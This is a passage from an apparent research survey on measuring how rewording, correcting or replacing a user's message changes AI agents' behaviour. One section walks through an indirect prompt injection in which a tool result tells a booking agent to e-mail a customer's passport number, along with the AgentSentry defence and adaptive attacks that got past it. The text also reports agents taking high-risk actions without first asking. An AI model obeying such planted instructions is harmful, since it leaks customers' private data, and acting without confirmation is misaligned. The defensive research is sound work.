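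Siyan and colleagues also give counts for a larger set of pairs. Asking about the move just played added a report on the board in 86 of 131 pairs and removed one in one pair, a net change of 65 percentage points. Turning a suggestion into an open request added the best move in 155 of 343 pairs and removed it in 10, a net change of 42 points. The opposite edit removed the best move in 98 of 384 pairs and added it in 14, a net change of −22 points. The first two effects are somewhat smaller than in the table but still very large.

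The counts can also be checked against ordinary variation in the assistant's replies. If the wording made no difference, the two replies in a pair could still differ, but the best move should then appear about as often as it disappears. A split of 155 to 10 is far too uneven for that. The researchers used the McNemar test, which is based on this comparison and ignores pairs in which both replies contain the best move or neither does.

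The two opposite edits shift the result by 48 points in one direction and 20 in the other. The earlier conversation may explain the difference. A player who has been asking for answers has usually been getting them, and the assistant may keep giving them even when the next message only suggests a move. Another possible reason is that the rewriting model had to invent a suggestion, and if it picked a poor square, the assistant would have had good reason to name a better one.

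The result for reports on the board is less secure than the result for the best move because it rests on fewer pairs and less reliable labels. When a person labelled 50 of the assistant's replies, their agreement with the models' labels had a kappa of 0.81 for naming the best move but only 0.51 for reporting on the board.

### The same edits on four assistants

The researchers repeated both edits with three other models in the assistant's place. The messages, boards and conversation histories stayed the same.

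| Assistant | Reports on the board after asking about the last move | Names the best move after an open request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% → 94% | 46% → 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 64% | 33% → 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% → 100% | 15% → 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% → 85% | 3% → 28% |

All eight changes were in the expected direction, but their sizes varied a lot. An open request raised the share of replies with the best move by 55 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 18 for Claude Sonnet 5, which still left out the move two times out of three. The three added models had only 33 or 40 pairs for each edit, so their percentages are uncertain.

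Siyan and colleagues suggest that the size of the effect depends on how often each model gives the answer anyway. A model that nearly always gives it has little room to do so more often, and one that rarely gives it may still withhold it when asked. Both explanations are plausible, but the idea needs a separate test because it could account for a small effect in either kind of model. The models may also differ in how they interpret an instruction to help players reason while allowing them to have the answer.

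These edits deliberately change the request, so the assistant was right to respond differently. The experiment is still useful because it confirms that a small edit to a real message can produce a clear and repeatable change. An evaluator of the booking agent could similarly include an edit that should change its behaviour, such as asking for the afternoon flight, to check that the measurement can detect a change.

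The researchers make a causal claim only about the assistant's next reply. In the original study, players who explained their thinking more often did better in later games played without help (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for solutions more often did worse (−0.22). Rewriting a message afterward can't show whether the way players asked caused these differences, because the players never saw the new replies.

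### Comparing the three experiments

| | DIVERT | SIM-VAIL | Coaching study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose messages | A simulated customer's | A simulated user's | Real players' |
| Which message | The one a model expects to matter most | The one before the first serious lapse | Questions and suggestions of set kinds |
| What the edit changes | Wording and sometimes facts | Pressure, and also beliefs and openness to help | The kind of question |
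| Comparison | Full runs, or branches with an ordinary new message | A fresh reply to the original message | A fresh reply to the original message |
| How far the model continues | To the end of the task | One reply | One reply |
| Result | Failed runs and failing tasks | Concern score from 1 to 10 | Whether the reply contains a report or the best move |

We can't rank the three settings by how sensitive the models were, because failures per 100,000 tokens, points of concern and percentages of replies have no common scale. The edits also differ too much in strength, since asking about a different move is a far bigger change than dropping "please".

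The coaching study has the cleanest comparison of the three. Its edits are short, the original messages are real, and it is clear exactly what changed. Its weakness here is that the assistant only talks. DIVERT is the only study in which the model acts through tools and a program checks the outcome, but it has no branches with the recorded message. A study of curt customers would need rewrites like those of Siyan and colleagues and continuations like those of Nakash and colleagues.

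Repeating some of the branches would also help. SIM-VAIL and the coaching study compare only one reply to each version of a message, so they can't show which conversations the wording affected most.

The numbers also call for caution because developers have since replaced the models in the DIVERT and SIM-VAIL experiments. The newest chatbots in SIM-VAIL were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from August and September 2025. In that study, newer versions generally behaved better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. When an agent fails often, as GPT-OSS-120B did on more than half of its airline runs, an edit can also affect the results, or seem to, much more than when an agent rarely fails. In the coaching study, which is more recent, the effect of the same edit differed as much as threefold between the four assistants. The direction of these effects may well hold for newer models,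 but their size has to be measured again.

### Newer designs

Two studies from November 2026 use related designs. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* replayed work sessions with normal and deliberately faulty simulated users, both played by GPT-5.6 Terra. The original sessions included long projects with a median of 26 user messages. Each replay had a new copy of the agent and its own workspace, so files from one replay couldn't affect another. Because the study changed the simulated user's behavior throughout and started each replay from the opening message, its design is better for testing a simulator than for measuring the effect of one sentence.

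*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* comes closer to testing manner, although the speaker is another agent, not a user. It uses social-deduction games, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly on the other side. The researchers ran 30 games with deepseek-chat in every role and saved the state at the start of each in-game day. They then replayed each day with one player's speech rewritten, for example to be more or less polite, and did this for every living player.

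All the replays share model calls up to that player's first rewritten speech. After that, every player responds afresh. The researchers decided against rewriting every player's speeches except one's because the replays would then share very little, which would add noise and cost.

They also ran the unedited control twice for each player and day, a simple precaution that the three earlier experiments lack. The difference between the two control runs measures the ordinary variation between runs. The booking example could use the same arrangement, with the impatient turn 3 in one set of branches and the original message in two others. The main difference from the booking example is that the rewriting in the games covers everything a player says in a day, so a measured effect would belong to that day's speech as a whole and not to any one message.

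## Deciding whether a large or a small shift is a fault

To judge a shift, the evaluator first has to decide what the edit should have changed. In the Othello study, the share of replies that included a report on the board rose by 78 percentage points when players asked about their last move instead of their next one. This large shift was not a fault, because the players were asking for something else. A shift of only 10 points would be much harder to justify if it happened because a booking customer dropped the word "please".

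| | The agent's behaviour changed | The agent's behaviour stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| It should have changed | Correct: the customer switches to the 15:30, and the agent books the 15:30 | Failure to use what the user said: the customer switches to the 15:30, and the agent books the 9:10 |
| It should have stayed the same | Fragility: the customer picks the 9:10 impatiently, and the agent charges the card without waiting for a yes | Correct: the customer picks the 9:10 impatiently, and the agent still waits for a yes |

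When the agent should change its behaviour, it has to change it in the right way. If the customer asks to move the outbound flight to Sunday and the agent moves the return flight instead, the shift is large but the booking is wrong. The evaluator should therefore write down the expected change before running any branches.

A single sensitivity score doesn't distinguish between the two faults, which are changing behaviour after a rewording and failing to change it after a correction. Suppose an evaluator tests three agents with ten rewordings and ten corrections each. The first agent changes its behaviour after 1 rewording and 9 corrections, the second after 5 of each, and the third after 9 rewordings and 1 correction. Each agent changed after 10 of the 20 edits, so all three score 50%, although the first responded correctly to 18 edits and the third to only 2.

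*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) defines perfect semantic invariance as giving the same output on every problem after a rewrite that keeps the meaning. An agent that ignored its user completely would meet that definition, so testing only with rewordings isn't enough. An evaluation needs both edits that should change nothing and edits that should change something specific, like CheckList's invariance and directional tests, with a separate result for each kind.

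### Wording changes and layout changes in AgentDiff

AgentDiff is the largest of these studies of edits that should change nothing. Zhang and Guo tested ten models on school maths, competition maths and questions that require combining several documents. Each model worked in two set-ups, one where it reasons in writing before answering and one where it alternates reasoning with actions. This gave 60 combinations, and eight more compared different paraphrasing models, for a total of 68. The agents answered 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 rewrites.

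For each type of rewrite, Zhang and Guo counted how often the agent's final answer differed from its answer to the original question. They then compared two averages:

gap = (paraphrase + synonym) ÷ 2 − (reordering + layout + distractor) ÷ 3

If answers changed after 40% of paraphrases and 30% of synonym swaps, the average would be 35%. If they changed after 20% of reorderings, 10% of layout changes and 15% of distractors, the average would be 15%, and the gap would be 20 percentage points. The measured gap, after matching the edits for size, averaged 19.69 points and was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations.

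The average gap depends heavily on the Qwen family of models. The 48 combinations without Qwen models average 11.10 points, so the 20 Qwen combinations must average about 40. Seven of the ten models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the result is weak evidence about the large models that companies use as agents today.

Zhang and Guo don't report any unedited re-runs, so ordinary variation probably accounts for some of the changed answers. The gap between the two rates is safer to rely on than either rate alone, because the same variation affects both and mostly cancels out.

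Faulty rewrites are a bigger worry because they are probably more common among the paraphrases and synonym swaps than among the presentation changes. Fixed rules made the presentation changes, but a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases and chose the synonyms. A slightly larger Qwen model kept the meaning in only 78% of its paraphrases of science questions. Zhang and Guo filtered their rewrites with another model, but any faulty paraphrases that got through could add to the gap. They also tried other paraphrasing models on eight combinations. The pattern of gaps was similar with a larger Qwen model (a correlation of 0.79) but much less so with MiMo-V2.5-Pro (0.34), so an agent's apparent fragility depends partly on which model writes the paraphrases.

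The most informative check used an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, which Zhang and Guo had kept out of the main study. They had predicted that the gap would appear when a capable model works on tasks it can manage. The gap was positive in three of the four such combinations, but averaged only 1.08 points across all four. Wording changes generally seem to affect answers more than layout changes do, but 20 points is probably far too high an estimate for a capable agent.

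The same model usually kept its first action while its later reasoning drifted. Its thoughts were less similar to those in the original run after a wording change than after a presentation change, by 0.056 at step 2 and 0.093 at step 3. The difference did not appear at step 1, as it should have if the agent were just repeating the new words. The drift also lasted 0.17 steps longer after wording changes, but in the main study that result held only for school maths.

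When a message is changed in the middle of a conversation, earlier messages might keep the agent's behavior stable. But a misreading might also spread through the agent's later actions, as *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* warns. AgentDiff edits only opening questions, so its results can't show which is more common.

### When the user changes the request

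The opposite fault is to carry on as if the user had said nothing new. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* tests for this by taking a complete benchmark question with a known answer and inventing earlier turns that lead to it. Over the conversation, the user can reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (New York becomes Brooklyn) or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking a table). The last turn always arrives at the original question, so the benchmark's own checker can still grade the answer.

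In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, so there are up to seven user turns. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the user asks for everything at once and when the request evolves.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
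| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

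All nine models had nearly mastered school maths, but each lost between 16 and 22 points on it. Longer conversations don't explain these losses. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% with four turns, 87.5% when three more turns only repeated earlier ones, and 82.0% when the extra turns changed the request.

Simple corrections caused little of the drop in scores. With two revisions alone, GPT-5.5 lost 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks and gained 4 on code repair. Two task switches lowered its score by 11.5 points on maths and 15 on database queries. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two switches. A current model would therefore probably handle "Actually, make it the afternoon flight", but might misidentify the current request if the customer left the booking to ask about a refund and came back.

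Models do much worse when a conversation contains many abandoned requests. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which the user replaces values and withdraws conditions. They kept a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the checker's verdict. In the hardest version, the share of tasks that eight recent models solved completely fell by 34 to 45 points, with Claude Opus 4.7 dropping from 59.2% to 18.4%. Length was again a minor factor. The average score was 0.778 for a single complete request, 0.734 for a control with the same number of turns but no changes of mind, and 0.469 when the user changed their mind. Some agents noticed a change but applied it wrongly, for example by putting the new value in the wrong input of a function call.

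An agent that notices a new goal may still fail to meet it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on customer-service tasks in which the user moves on to another goal. On the benchmark's new airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged the new goal without handing over to a human in 92.2% of changes, compared with 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-4o's overall success score on those tasks, which gives partial credit, was only 59.5%.

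Sometimes the right change is for the agent to stop and ask a question, as with "The Saturday one". Bao and colleagues tested agents on operating-system and database tasks in which the request contained a false assumption or lacked a necessary value. In over 70% of cases, the agents took a high-risk action without first asking an effective question.

None of these studies continues the same conversation with and without one correction, so they don't measure the effect of a single message. An evaluator can measure it with the usual snapshots, but needs a new answer key for the edited branches. If turn 3 becomes "The afternoon flight, please", the database should show the customer on the 15:30 flight with no extra charge.

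### Is the user or a tool result driving the agent?

Replacing the user's message can also help identify what caused an action. Suppose the flight search returns a note from a partner's website in which an attacker instructs booking agents to e-mail the customer's passport number to a certain address before any change. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads through its tools. If the agent is about to send that e-mail, its software needs to determine whether the customer's request or the note is responsible.

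The basic test removes the customer's request and checks whether the agent still tries to send the e-mail. If it does, the request is very unlikely to be the reason. This edit deliberately breaks the rule about preserving the user's intent.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a defence around this idea in *AgentSentry*. After a tool returns a result and before the agent acts on it, the software restores a snapshot and compares up to four versions of the next step, without carrying out any of the proposed actions. In two versions, it replaces the user's message with a fixed probe, which asks whether the tool results contain instructions aimed at the agent and, if so, for their exact text and the action they call for. The software then removes that text from the tool result for the other comparisons.

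| | Tool result as returned | Hidden instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's own message | The agent proposes the e-mail | The agent asks the customer to confirm the flight |
| Probe in place of the message | The agent quotes the note and names the e-mail | The agent finds no instruction |

The top row provides the main evidence. The customer wants the same thing in both versions, so if the e-mail disappears along with the note, the agent was acting on the note. The bottom row supports this by showing that the removed text called for the e-mail. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't treat the probe's result alone as enough, because the agent may have noticed the note without obeying it, in which case its next action for the customer is fine. Two further rules catch attacks that build up over several steps or take effect later.

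When the software detects an attack, it removes the instruction and lets the agent continue with the customer's task. The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with 949 attacks on each of three models.

| Model | Successful attacks, without → with the defence | User's task completed under attack, without → with | False alarms on harmless tasks |
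|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 50.4% → 74.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% → 0% | 40.2% → 71.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 0% | 57.7% → 82.5% | 4.1% |

These results are excellent, though they come from older models. The defence also increases the average time for a harmless task with Qwen3-Max from 17 to 38 seconds. In a separate test with longer tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The researchers also designed attacks to get around the defence. Of the 19 that worked on an unprotected agent, 2 also worked on the protected one. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so the defence had no instruction to remove.

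The probe has to be very different from the user's message. When the researchers used a paraphrase of that message as the probe, 21.1% of attacks on office tasks succeeded, almost as many as when no instructions were removed (22.5%). A paraphrase doesn't prompt the model to point out hidden instructions, so the software has little to remove.

AgentSentry runs each version only once, which is sensible for a defence that has to act quickly, but one run is too few to measure how often tool results override the user's instructions.

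### Tone, distress and stated expertise

People don't always agree on whether the agent should have changed its behaviour. Few would object if an agent apologised to an angry customer and not to a calm one, but compensation is harder to judge. Under the τ-bench airline policy, the agent may offer a certificate after a delay only if the customer complains. If two gold members were on the same late flight and only one complained, the agent could offer a certificate only to that one. The agent would be following the policy, but the other customer might reasonably think it unfair.

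Displeasure can also be part of the request. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) uses simulated airline and retail customers instructed to make their dissatisfaction clear and seek a fair response. Rewriting such a complaint in a cheerful tone would remove some of what the customer wants the company to address.

A distressed message usually contains new information. A customer who writes "My father is dying and I have to be there on Saturday morning" has given the agent good reasons to recommend the earlier flight and not to mention seat upgrades. The agent should still confirm the price, since an upset person is more likely to pick the wrong flight. It is hard to say whether the agent should waive the $40 charge. A human employee with some discretion might do so out of kindness, but if the agent always did, customers could avoid the charge by lying about a dying relative.

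Stated expertise raises a similar problem because the agent usually can't verify it. A customer who says "I'm a travel agent, so spare me the fare rules" has asked for a shorter explanation, but the airline still needs their approval before charging the card. The stakes are higher in medicine, where a detailed answer about doses may be useful to a nurse but dangerous to someone pretending to be one.

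How people speak is also hard to separate from how much they tell the agent. Bao and colleagues tested simulated users with five decision-making styles. Averaged over seven models, agents succeeded with 70.1% of hurried, impulsive users but only 56.6% of those who avoided giving details. Agents probably did worse with the second group because it gave them less information, which wouldn't be discrimination against a personality.

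Before running the branches, the evaluator can sort the agent's behaviours into those that must stay the same, those that must change and those that may do either. For the impatient turn 3, the price must stay the same and the agent must still wait for a yes, but the length of the reply and any apology may vary. The company's policy settles some cases. For the rest, several people can independently label the expected behaviour. Where they disagree, the evaluator should report the shift without calling it a fault.

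### When no shift means very little

An agent can look unaffected by an edit because its behaviour was almost certain from the start. Suppose an impatient message halves the odds that the agent waits for a yes, where the odds are the chance that it waits divided by the chance that it doesn't. The same push produces very different shifts depending on the starting rate:

| Waits for a yes, original message | Waits for a yes, impatient message | Shift | Branches per arm for 80% power |
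|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | −17 points | About 130 |
| 90% | 82% | −8 points | About 280 |
| 99% | 98% | −1 point | About 2,400 |

With 20 branches in each set, an evaluator would almost certainly see no effect in the last case. The airline could be pleased with an agent that waits 98% of the time, but it shouldn't conclude that impatience has no influence. In a more confusing conversation, where the agent would otherwise wait 50% of the time, the same impatience could do real harm.

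A score near its maximum also leaves no room to improve, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. Rana and colleagues measured whether the inputs to each tool call were valid, and the average was already 98.6%, so they reported other measures separately. The zeros for code repair in the table of evolving requests are an example of a floor effect, the same problem at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.1 scored 0% after two task switches, both before and after the researchers added revisions and new details, but this doesn't show that the additions were harmless. The model often used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 76% both with and without changes, had a limit of 200.

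Evaluators can choose prefixes where the agent succeeds between about 20% and 80% of the time without the edit, then measure the edit's effect on a fresh set of branches. The result then describes difficult moments rather than typical ones, so it helps to report how many prefixes were excluded as too easy or too hard.

The measure may also be too coarse to show a loss. Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested one agent on live tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. When the user changed the request partway through, the agent's partial-credit score fell by 0.103, but the share of tasks it completed in full stayed the same, so someone measuring only full completion would have missed the loss.

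Broad categories can hide even larger changes. In a pilot of 80 runs, *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded the prompts of two small models that had no specific task. Each model stayed in the same broad category of outcome, such as producing files or only reading records, under every rewording. But one model produced a file in anywhere from 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording. In one scenario, the other model said that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. These percentages are rough because there were so few runs.

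*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scores the agent's procedure as well as the outcome on τ-bench's airline and retail customer-service tasks. Even a detailed measure can show no shift if two effects cancel out, which sometimes produces a shift of exactly zero when the runs share random draws.

A report of "no effect" should therefore include the unedited rate and the range of shifts that the data can't rule out. If the agent changed the booking without a yes in 2 of 20 branches with each version of turn 3, the measured shift is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points. A message that already accepts the flight and the price would be a better check that this measure can detect a change than a request for the 15:30, because the agent should then go ahead without asking again. A customer who asks for the 15:30 should still get the chance to say yes to the new flight.
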